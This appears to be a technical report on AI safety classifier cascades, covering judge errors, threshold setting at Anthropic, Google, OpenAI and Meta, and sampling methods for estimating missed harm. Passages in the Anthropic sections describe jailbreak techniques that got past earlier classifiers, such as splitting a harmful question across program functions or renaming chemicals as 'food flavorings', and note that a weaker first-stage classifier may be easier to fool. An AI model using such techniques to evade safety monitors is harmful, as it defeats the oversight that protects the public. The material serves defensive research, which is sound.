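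Ten responses are enough to show that stronger judges do not catch nearly all confident misses, but too few to show that they catch almost none. A judge that catches 40% of confident misses would catch at most one in a sample of ten about 5% of the time. The share caught also depends on which labels define the confident misses. With a reference judge's labels, gpt-4o-mini caught between 23% and 65% of them, depending on the run.

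### Errors or disputed cases

None of the ten responses had a harmful label from both annotators, so it is unclear whether Jev made an error by passing them. Qwen3Guard labeled six of them "controversial" rather than "unsafe". Similarly, on sets outside safety where several people had graded each item, Rao and Callison-Burch found that 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the graders disagreed. Such disagreement would also explain why so many judges repeat the same errors, since the judges may all be applying one reasonable reading of the criterion while the label reflects another.

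Disagreement among graders can't explain the other 10 of those 72 errors, because the graders were unanimous on those items. The audit also sampled responses at the end of training, after most of the obvious harm had gone, so the remaining cases were bound to be more borderline. The audit is weak evidence about the 30 responses that Jev missed in WildGuardTest, which came from other models and have their own human labels. Several new annotators could relabel those 30 fairly quickly to show how many are clear errors.

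The result for the yes/no reward is also uncertain, because the audit covered only runs trained on Jev's probability. If the reference judges overstate confident misses by the same factor throughout training, the amount of real harm that passed still rose by more than half in those runs. If training produced more borderline responses that only the reference judges flag, the true increase could be much smaller.

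A disputed case needs a different remedy from an error. The operator has to define harm more precisely, or decide that one annotator's objection is enough for the most dangerous categories and accept more false alarms there.

### Checking again when the judge changes

Vendors update their judges, and a new version can have new confident misses even if its average accuracy is the same. TypeSafe released Jev 1.14.0 during Lee and colleagues' study, which had begun with 1.13.0. Rescoring all 4,324 offline items with the new version cost $0.14. It confidently missed 29 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, compared with 30 before, and again raised no confident false alarms. The two versions gave the same verdict on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the data set.

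The two versions may miss different responses even if their totals are similar, because a new version could fix one type of miss and introduce another. An operator should compare the lists of misses as well as the counts.

The researchers kept the old threshold of 0.93, at which 97.3% of the new version's confident verdicts were correct. Reapplying the original rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration items. That would have narrowed the review band from 0.07–0.93 to 0.14–0.86 without real evidence that the judge had improved. The researchers recommend changing the threshold only if the old one no longer meets the standard.

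After a version update to the judge, Lee and colleagues would rerun the offline checks, confirm the threshold, and measure the share and amount again in any training run that uses the new version. If a different judge replaces the old one, they would start over with a new threshold and a new human audit.

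## How deployed systems set thresholds and screen traffic

Nearly everything people send to a chat assistant is harmless, so a false positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 wrong refusals per million exchanges. The same rate would be a good result on most of the test sets described so far. Companies therefore aim for much lower rates and arrange their cascades differently from most of the earlier experiments.

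### One-sided screening

In most of those experiments, the first stage escalated only exchanges with mid-range scores. In production, the first stage often has a single low threshold, passing everything below it and escalating everything above it, including the exchanges with the highest scores.

The cost of a review explains the difference. In the example service, human reviews cost 0.45 each, which was too expensive for the top bin, so the classifier blocked those exchanges without review. Suppose a second model does the reviewing instead, at a cost of 0.02 per exchange, and is nearly always right. By the same formula, review is now worthwhile when the probability of harm is between 0.04% and 98%. Only the lowest bin, where 0.02% of exchanges are harmful, falls outside this range, so the operator sends the other 50,000 exchanges per million to the second model. The top bin holds 1,500 of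 these, so reviewing that bin costs 30 and prevents up to 600 false alarms.

Under this arrangement, the first stage can flag many harmless exchanges because the second stage clears them before any user gets a refusal. But the second stage doesn't check exchanges that the first stage passes, so the cascade's recall in the example can't exceed 90.5%.

### Comparing first stages at low false positive rates

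Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detail about this kind of screening. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheap way to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts sent to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. To reduce this cost, the researchers tried to reuse computations that the guarded model already performs. They trained each classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful.

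| First stage | How it produces a score | Cost, as a share of the guarded model | Performance on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | Reads the average activation over all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | Scores each token and tracks a running average | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | Adds a question about harm and reads the last token | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
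| One retrained layer | Retrains the last layer and shares all the others | 4.25% | Similar to a separate model costing 25% |

Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential, so the costs of the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are illustrative.

The mean probe did badly because a few harmful words have little effect on the average score of a long prompt. If three consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.0027. The moving-average probe adds half of each new token's score to half of the previous average, and uses the highest average as the final score. On the same prompt, the average rises to 0.45, 0.68 and 0.79, so the prompt scores 0.79. A single stray token at 0.9 would produce only 0.45.

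The researchers compared the classifiers using a version of the AUROC that puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate from 0% to 100%. Nine tenths of that width covers false positive rates above 10%, which no chat service would accept, and less than a hundredth covers rates from 0.1% to 1%. If one classifier's recall is 20 percentage points higher than another's in that low range and equal everywhere else, its AUROC is only 0.0018 higher. On a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, the same range makes up half of the width, and the difference is 0.10. The researchers considered comparing recall at one low false positive rate, but found this too noisy.

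### The average cost of a cascade

The average cost of screening an exchange with two stages is

C = C₁ + f × C₂

Here C₁ is the compute the first stage uses, C₂ is the compute the second stage uses, and f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage escalates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ignored harmful traffic in this calculation because there is so little of it.

The second stage in the experiments was a classifier as large as the guarded model, so C₂ was 100%. With a compute budget of 10%, an operator can escalate 9.9% of traffic if the first stage is the moving-average probe, and 5.75% if it is the retrained layer. With a budget of 5%, these figures fall to 4.9% and 0.75%. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the moving-average probe was better at budgets below 5%, because the retrained layer leaves almost no compute for the second stage. Both reduced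 compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

At some settings, the cascade performed slightly better than the second stage alone, even though the first stage could only remove prompts. The researchers think the first stage removed many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged, but few harmful ones.

That advantage might disappear when attackers target the cascade directly. The test set included 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked other Claude models without knowing about these classifiers. A direct attack only has to get the weaker model to classify a prompt as safe with high confidence, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this could be easier than fooling the stronger one.

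### Setting two thresholds on different data

Anthropic later tested cascades against direct attacks. It started with the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around that system. Attackers could split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings" so that its answer looked harmless when read without the prompt.

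The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together as the model writes the response. This made attacks harder but used 50% more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the exchange classifier.

They set the two thresholds on different data. The first stage decides which traffic to escalate to the second, and they chose a threshold for it that flagged the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming, in which people try to break the system. This stage escalated about 10% of traffic. The second stage decides what to refuse, and they set its threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, if it worked alone.

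In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe that reads the guarded model's activations at every token. Any token can trigger escalation, so the probe has to give low scores throughout a harmless exchange. Ordinary training makes this difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. If half of the exchanges with the same harmless opening later turn harmful, the score for that opening is pushed towards 0.5. The researchers instead averaged the logits over 16 tokens and weighted each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged logit. Positions with low scores then have little influence on training, while high scores in harmless exchanges have a large influence.

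At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, almost matching a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than that classifier did, which is a good reason to use it to escalate requests but not to refuse them.

For escalated exchanges, the cascade combines the logits of both stages:

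z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −2, the combined logit is 0.75, which gives a score of 0.68. If the classifier's logit is −5, the combined logit is −0.60, which gives a score of 0.35. Combining the two improved results because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the test set, so the measured gain may be slightly too high.

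The combination also gives the probe some influence over exchanges that it escalates with a low score. If the probe's logit is −3, the classifier's logit must exceed 3.7 to bring the combined score above 0.5. Anthropic has not published either of the final system's thresholds.

### What the final system costs and refuses

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. They used a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real exchanges without affecting them. The table compares the final system with the earlier ones. A serious jailbreak is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

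| System | Relative compute | Refusals on live traffic | Serious jailbreaks | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

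The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model, so the probe adds negligible compute. Screening a million exchanges therefore takes about as much compute as running the second stage on 55,000, provided that escalated exchanges are not longer than average.

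The same formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 for the two-classifier cascade, and the first stage accounts for more than three quarters of that. Replacing the small classifier with a probe should reduce compute by a factor of 0.43 / 0.055, or about 8, which matches the reduction the researchers report.

The final system cuts compute about 43-fold compared with running the older exchange classifier on all traffic. Running the second stage on only 5.5% of traffic accounts for a factor of 18, and the remaining factor of about 2.4 must come mostly from a newer classifier and more efficient software. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, whereas the original system added 23.7%.

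Out of a million exchanges, the system would escalate 55,000 and refuse 500, so the second stage clears about 99% of what it receives. The refusal rate also sets an upper limit on the false positive rate without any labels. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate would be slightly above 0.05% even if every refusal were a mistake.

The refusal rate does not measure precision, however. If 10 exchanges in a million were real attempts to get help with weapons and the system caught them all, 490 of the 500 refusals would be false alarms. Anthropic has not published the share of refusals that were justified, or the distribution of scores on live traffic.

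Anthropic describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which refused 0.38% more harmless queries than an unguarded model. The table shows a smaller drop of about a third, because the original design refused only 0.073% of live traffic when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt it. The final system also has a higher refusal rate than either of the two intermediate systems. The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces compute.

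The red-teaming results are encouraging but are based on few serious jailbreaks. The final system had one in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate in the table. The 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems. The researchers also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded models between campaigns.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that gets the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, in about 1,700 hours of work on the final system. Nobody found one for the two-classifier cascade during its bug bounty either, but experts outside the programme later found some with considerable effort and automated tools. The result for the final system may therefore also depend on how hard people have tried.

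### Google's weighted errors

Google has used activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the research behind them, including an explicit rule for setting the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold with the lowest value of

(50 × false positive rate + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

on validation data. Under this rule, reducing the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points is worth missing up to 1 point more of the attacks.

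The weights apply to rates, so the number of false alarms they treat as equal to one miss depends on how common attacks are. The false positive rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate, so a rise of 0.1 points in the false positive rate counts the same as a rise of 1 point in the miss rate. At the example service's base rate of 0.2%, those rises are about 1,000 more false alarms and 20 more misses per million exchanges. The rule therefore treats one miss as equal to 50 false alarms, which happens to be the ratio in the example. If only one exchange in 100,000 were an attack, the same weights would treat one miss as equal to 10,000 false alarms.

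The validation data contained only short prompts, and some thresholds failed badly on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the error rates of three probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers instructed to detect attacks. The mean probe averages over all tokens. The maximum probe adds up the highest token scores from 20 separate scoring functions. The selected probe averages over windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest average.

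| Test set | Mean probe | Maximum probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short coding requests | 1.05% | 1.12% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long coding requests | 0.5% | 82.14% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short | 13.69% | 9.51% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, long | 99.13% | 0.0% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks, disguised in a narrative | 47.56% | 38.52% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

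The mean probe missed nearly every long attack because the surrounding code diluted the signal. The maximum probe raised false alarms on long prompts, since a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens will usually contain a few that score high by chance. An operator who had tested only on short prompts would have expected similar false alarm rates from both.

Google's cascade has two thresholds and sends cases that score between them to a language model. When it sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either model alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These figures probably describe different settings, because sending 8% of cases to Flash costs about a twelfth as much as running it on everything, assuming cases of average length, while a fiftieth of the cost covers only about 2% of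 cases. The error bars are wide, and most overlap.

This design blocks the highest-scoring prompts without a second check. The selected probe wrongly flags 0.7% of short coding requests, far above Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate, although coding requests are easier to confuse with cyberattacks than most traffic is. All the error rates come from test sets. Google says the research informed the probes it has deployed, but the paper does not report those probes' refusal rate on live traffic.

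### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and other tools, describes safeguards with two stages. A fast classifier has the easier task of deciding whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the content falls into a forbidden category, such as help with making a biological weapon. The two stages check user messages, the agent's calls to external tools and its final output.

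OpenAI set the first threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. In testing, the classifier reached 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision. For every 100 items about biology, it therefore escalates about 130, including 96 that are about biology and 34 that aren't. If 3% of traffic were about biology, it would escalate about 3.9% of all traffic. The system card doesn't include the actual share of traffic about biology.

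The reasoning model had 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision on a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The two stages together would catch about 80% of attacks if both recall figures applied to the same attacks and the errors were independent, but neither assumption is safe. Ordinary attacks are easier to catch than the ones in this set, and an attacker who disguises a question well enough to fool the reasoning model may also hide the fact that it is about biology.

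OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need weeks or months of repeated requests, so it does not rely on catching every exchange. It also scans conversations to find accounts to ban. Repeated requests give the monitors more chances to catch the person, but these chances aren't independent, because a jailbreak that works once will often work again. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to the reasoning monitor's chains of thought and OpenAI's policy text, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI says it fixed all seven.

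The table compares the three companies' designs.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first stage looks for | Harmful exchanges about weapons | Requests for cyberattacks | Anything about biology |
| Rule for the first threshold | Flag most known attacks (two-classifier version) | Lowest weighted error | At least 95% recall on the topic |
| What it escalates | Everything above the threshold | Scores between two thresholds | Everything above the threshold |
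| Share escalated | 5.5% of live traffic | About 8% of test cases | Not given |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cybersecurity capability. A topic filter would screen out less traffic in cybersecurity than in biology, because requests about code are a large part of an assistant's traffic. The Gemini researchers also note that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble common defensive ones.

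Making a chat model safer can also lower its monitor's precision. ChatGPT agent gave safe responses to 87.9% of difficult prompts from experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety, which left 12.1% for the monitors to catch. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model responds to difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. A safer model produces fewer harmful responses, but a monitor may still wrongly flag just as many harmless ones. If a monitor correctly flags 10 responses per million and wrongly flags another 10, halving the harmful responses lowers its precision from 50% to 33% at the same threshold.

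The companies reported all of these figures themselves. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI, have attacked versions of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, but those attacks don't verify the reported refusal or escalation rates.

### Meta's higher threshold for removal

In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would raise its thresholds for removing content automatically, requiring "a much higher degree of confidence", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. For less serious violations, Meta would act only when a user complained. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the change a trade-off that would make the filters catch less, as quoted in Truth on the Market (2025).

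Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company then raised its thresholds, switched off systems that made too many mistakes and in some cases added layers of review. Mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a drop of more than 75%.

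Meta also removed much less content, so a fall in the number of mistakes doesn't prove that the remaining removals are more accurate. EMARKETER reports in *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. If precision had stayed the same, mistaken removals in that category would also have fallen by 54%.

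Precision has improved, but by less than one would expect from the number of mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. Even a small rate can mean a lot of mistakes, because people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

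According to Meta's page on the precision metric, people label samples of its enforcement actions, and a third reviewer decides when two disagree. These samples can't show how much harmful content the higher thresholds let through. For that, Meta uses prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Prevalence stayed roughly level for most categories but about tripled for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

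| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Mostly changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
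| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

The fourth-quarter figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta mentions the effort to reduce mistakes only in its explanation for early 2025, where it also names a second cause. Because the labelling changed, figures from before and after mid-2025 aren't fully comparable. The Post Millennial notes that Meta also relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, including restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. Some posts that used to count as violations therefore no longer do.

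To separate the effect of the thresholds from these other changes, an outside researcher would need the old and new thresholds, the scores of posts that fell between them, and labels for a sample of those posts. Meta's integrity reports include none of these.

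## Allocating human labels to measure what the classifier misses

Reviewers who correct the classifier's decisions mostly see exchanges it was unsure about. To measure how much harm it misses, people also have to label exchanges that it passed with high confidence, although nearly all of them are harmless and few of the labels will change a decision.

### Neyman allocation

Suppose the operator sorts the traffic into bins by score, with N_b exchanges in bin b. People label a random n_b of these and find x_b harmful ones. The estimated number of harmful exchanges in all the traffic is

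H = Σ N_b × (x_b / n_b)

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. If a share r_b of the bin is harmful, the labels in it have a standard deviation of σ_b = √(r_b (1 − r_b)), and the variance of the estimate is

Σ N_b² σ_b² / n_b

One more label in bin b lowers the variance by about N_b² σ_b² / n_b². If this figure is higher in one bin than in another, the operator can improve the estimate by moving a label to the bin where it is higher. The best allocation makes the figure equal in all bins, which means that

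n_b = n × N_b σ_b / Σ N_k σ_k

where n is the total number of labels and the sum covers all bins. Under this rule, known as Neyman allocation, a bin gets more labels if it is large or if harmful and harmless exchanges are more evenly mixed in it.

The table applies the rule to the four-bin example with 10,000 labels. The last column shows where 10,000 reviews would go if the aim were instead to correct decisions, using the costs from the earlier example.

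| Score | Exchanges | Share harmful | σ | N × σ | Labels to measure harm | Reviews to correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 950,000 | 0.02% | 0.014 | 13,434 | 6,660 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 40,000 | 1% | 0.099 | 3,980 | 1,970 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 8,500 | 6% | 0.237 | 2,019 | 1,000 | 8,500 |
| 0.9 and above | 1,500 | 60% | 0.490 | 735 | 360 | 0 |

Two thirds of the labels go to the lowest bin, which gets none under escalation. The estimated number of harmful exchanges has a standard error of about 202, compared with 447 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 49,000 labels to bring the standard error down to 202.

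The estimate for the lowest bin alone is still poor. By labeling 6,660 exchanges there, people would find an average of 1.3 harmful ones, each of which stands for 143 exchanges in the traffic. The standard error is about 165, while the true number of harmful exchanges in the bin is 190. To reduce the error to 38, a fifth of the true number, people would have to label about 125,000 exchanges there.

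The best allocation also depends on what the operator wants to estimate. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, show that a quantity combining several averages needs its own allocation. Recall is one such quantity. At a threshold of 0.5, errors in the count of missed harm affect the estimate of recall more than errors in the count of caught harm, so the best allocation shifts to about 7,240, 2,140, 450 and 170 labels. Even with this allocation, the estimate would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points when the true value is 70.5%.

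### Guessing the rates in advance

The formula requires the share of harm in each bin, which is what the operator is trying to find out. The usual solution is to label a small pilot sample first. A pilot of 3,000 labels from the lowest bin would find no harm more than half the time. If it finds none, the bin could still contain about 950 harmful exchanges by the zero-failure bound. With that many, recall at a threshold of 0.5 would be 51% instead of 70.5%.

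If an operator took the pilot's result literally and set the bin's rate to zero, the formula would give the bin no labels and nobody would find the harm in it. Using the upper bound of 0.1% as the guess is much safer. The lowest bin then gets about 8,170 labels, and the standard error rises only from 202 to 216. This guess is five times too high, and one five times too low would have the same effect on the standard error, so a rough guess is good enough as long as it isn't zero.

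A second classifier can make the lowest bin easier to measure. Suppose it flags 1% of the exchanges there, including half of the 190 harmful ones. The operator can treat the flagged exchanges as a separate bin of 9,500, of which 1% are harmful. Reallocating the labels then reduces the standard error from 202 to 171, so the operator could match the original error with about 28% fewer labels. Lee and colleagues divided their audit of 200 responses in a similar way. The second classifier may miss many of the same harmful exchanges as the first, but the estimate remains sound because people also label a sample of the exchanges that both classifiers passed.

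### Weighting the labels

About 300 of the 10,000 labelled exchanges in the example would be harmful. That is 3%, fifteen times the true rate, because people labelled risky exchanges far more often than safe ones. The operator corrects for this by dividing each label by the probability that people would label that exchange:

H = Σ Y_i / π_i

The sum covers the labelled exchanges. Y_i is 1 if exchange i is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and π_i is the probability that the exchange is labelled. A harmful exchange from the lowest bin has a π of 0.7% and counts as 143, while one from the top bin has a π of 24% and counts as about four.

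The formula also works without bins if the labelling probability varies smoothly with the score, provided that the operator records that probability and every exchange has some chance of selection. Labels from the review band alone can't be reweighted into an estimate for all traffic, because exchanges outside the band had no chance of selection.

### Prediction-powered inference

The operator also has scores for all the exchanges that nobody labelled. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use such predictions to narrow a confidence interval without assuming anything about the model that made them. The operator averages the predictions over the traffic, then uses the labelled sample to estimate their average error and remove it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with a tuning weight, λ:

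θ = (λ / U) Σ g_j + (1 / L) Σ (Y_i − λ g_i)

Here θ is the estimated share of harm and g is the prediction. The first sum covers the U unlabelled exchanges and the second covers the L labelled ones. The second sum cancels any bias that g introduces in the first, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 uses them in full.

Suppose people label 10,000 random exchanges from the example, and g is the classifier's yes/no verdict at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier flags 1% of the traffic, including about 100 of the labelled exchanges. People find about 20 of the 10,000 harmful, so the correction is −0.8 percentage points and the estimate is 0.2%, the true rate. But with λ = 1, the standard error of the harmful count is 955, more than twice the 447 from the labels alone, because the classifier's many false alarms add more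 noise than its correct flags remove. The best λ, about 0.14, lowers the standard error only to 424.

Better predictions reduce the standard error more. If g is the share of harm in the exchange's bin, taken from earlier labels, the standard error is 378, still much higher than the 202 from Neyman allocation. When harm is this rare, choosing which exchanges to label reduces the error more than making better use of randomly chosen labels.

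### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combined the two ideas. A model predicts every label, and people label each item with a probability that depends on how uncertain the model is:

θ = (1 / n) Σ [ f_i + (Y_i − f_i) × ξ_i / π_i ]

The sum covers all n items, f is the prediction, and ξ is 1 if people label the item and 0 if they don't. Every item contributes its prediction, and a labelled item also contributes the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar unlabelled items.

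The best labelling probability is provably proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, E[(Y − f)²]. If f is the share of harmful items in a bin, this square root equals σ_b, so the rule matches Neyman allocation.

For yes/no labels, the rule they suggest in practice makes the labelling probability proportional to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), without a square root. The two rules differ little for common outcomes but a lot for rare harm. If p is each bin's share of harm, the square-root rule makes an exchange in the top bin 35 times as likely to be labelled as one in the lowest bin. The practical rule makes it 2,000 times as likely, until the whole top bin is labelled. The lowest bin would then get only about 1,470 of the 10,000 labels, and the standard error would be about 359.

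Zrnic and Candès also recommend mixing the rule with uniform random sampling, so that items with confident predictions keep a reasonable chance of selection. Without this, a badly mistaken prediction can make the estimate very inaccurate. If a harmful exchange with a one in 100,000 chance of being labeled is selected, it counts as 100,000 exchanges in the estimate. In the example, mixing the two rules equally lowers the standard error from 359 to about 211, close to the best possible.

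The reported reductions in labelling are large, but none comes from moderation. Zrnic and Candès say their method can reduce the number of labels needed by over 80% compared with ordinary random sampling, based on data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), the estimates can become very noisy when the model's uncertainty scores are poor. Ma and Candès address this by learning from data how the labelling probability should rise with uncertainty, instead of assuming the relationship is linear. They used chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below 40. Their estimates were as precise as those from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels.

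When a safety classifier confidently misses something, its uncertainty score is wrong. A curve learned from past labels can't correct for a new attack that always scores near 0. Only the uniform part of the mixture protects against such an attack, so the operator should keep it even if past data suggest that it wastes labels.

### Cheap and expensive raters

The methods above assume that the operator already has predictions for all the traffic. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, included the cost of the predictions. A cheap rater scores every sampled item, an expensive one rates some of them, and the budget has to cover both. If every item has the same chance of an expensive rating, the best probability is

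π = √[ (c_g / c_h) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE) ]

Here c_g and c_h are the costs of a cheap and an expensive rating, MSE is the average squared difference between the two ratings, and Var(H) is the variance of the expensive ratings. If the MSE is near or above Var(H), the cheap ratings don't help, and the operator should pay for an expensive rating on every sampled item.

A classifier can be very accurate and still fail this test. In the example, its verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 are 99.08% correct, which gives an MSE of 0.0092. That is well above Var(H), which is only 0.0020 because so few exchanges are harmful. If the operator replaces each verdict with the share of exchanges in its bin that are harmful, the MSE falls to 0.0014. If a score costs a thousandth as much as a human label, people should then label about 5% of the sampled exchanges.

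For probabilities that vary between items, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues use the square root of the expected squared error, capped at 1. They tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. The cheap rater was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and the expensive one was the majority verdict of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The method needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would require to bring the typical error down to 0.05. It needed about 50% when they kept only the comparisons in the highest and lowest quarters of estimated uncertainty.

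On a question-answering task with human labels, choosing items by uncertainty was only slightly better than sampling at a fixed rate, because the cheap rater's estimated uncertainty varied little between items. When the researchers had no similar data set from which to take the method's settings, they first got expensive ratings for 200 items. At the example's base rate of 0.2%, two thirds of such samples would contain no harmful exchange, so an operator would need to draw the starting sample mostly from exchanges with high scores and weight it to correct for the uneven sampling.

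### Prevalence on large platforms

Social media companies have estimated undetected harm for years. Facebook (2019) said it measures how often people see violating content because content does harm when people see it, and a few posts get most of the views. Meta publishes the result as a range, such as 18 to 20 views in every 10,000. For violations that people rarely see, it gives only an upper limit.

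Missed violations can be so rare that they are hard to measure. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) describes a large social network where between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the items left after automated removal broke a rule. On many days reviewers found no violations, even in a carefully chosen sample, so the system reported the upper end of the confidence interval for the violation rate. With simple random sampling, reviewers would have to label about 300,000 items and find no violations to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

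Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a much fuller account of the system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. It draws a sample every day, choosing each item with a probability p proportional to

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views, s is a classifier's risk score, and ε is a small constant that keeps low-scoring items in the running. Pinterest usually sets ν and γ to 1. The estimate then divides by the sampling probability:

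prevalence = Σ (C_i Y_i / p_i) / Σ (C_i / p_i)

The score affects only the chance of selection for human labeling. It is never used as a label, so changing the classifier's threshold doesn't change the estimate. In a chat service, each exchange usually has one reader, so the operator could set C to 1 for every exchange or replace it with a weight for how serious the harm would be.

In three policy areas, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violating items per label when it used the scores to choose its sample as when it sampled by views alone. The number of labels needed for a given precision probably fell by a smaller factor. In the researchers' simulation, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9%, a factor of 3.8. The confidence interval became 46% narrower, which is equivalent to having about 3.4 times as many labels.

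Sampling high scores even more heavily can widen the interval. With γ = 4, it was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1, because the sample rarely contains a low-scoring violation and any that it does contain gets a very large weight. Real traffic is also likely to have more low-scoring violations than the simulation, which assumes that only about 3 in a million violating items score below 0.1. In the example, 9.5% of harmful exchanges did. More of these confident misses would make the interval wider.

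The researchers then made the simulated classifier worse. Moderate degradation widened the interval by 27% and severe degradation by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. A poor classifier makes this kind of measurement less precise without biasing it, but in a cascade it lets more harm through.

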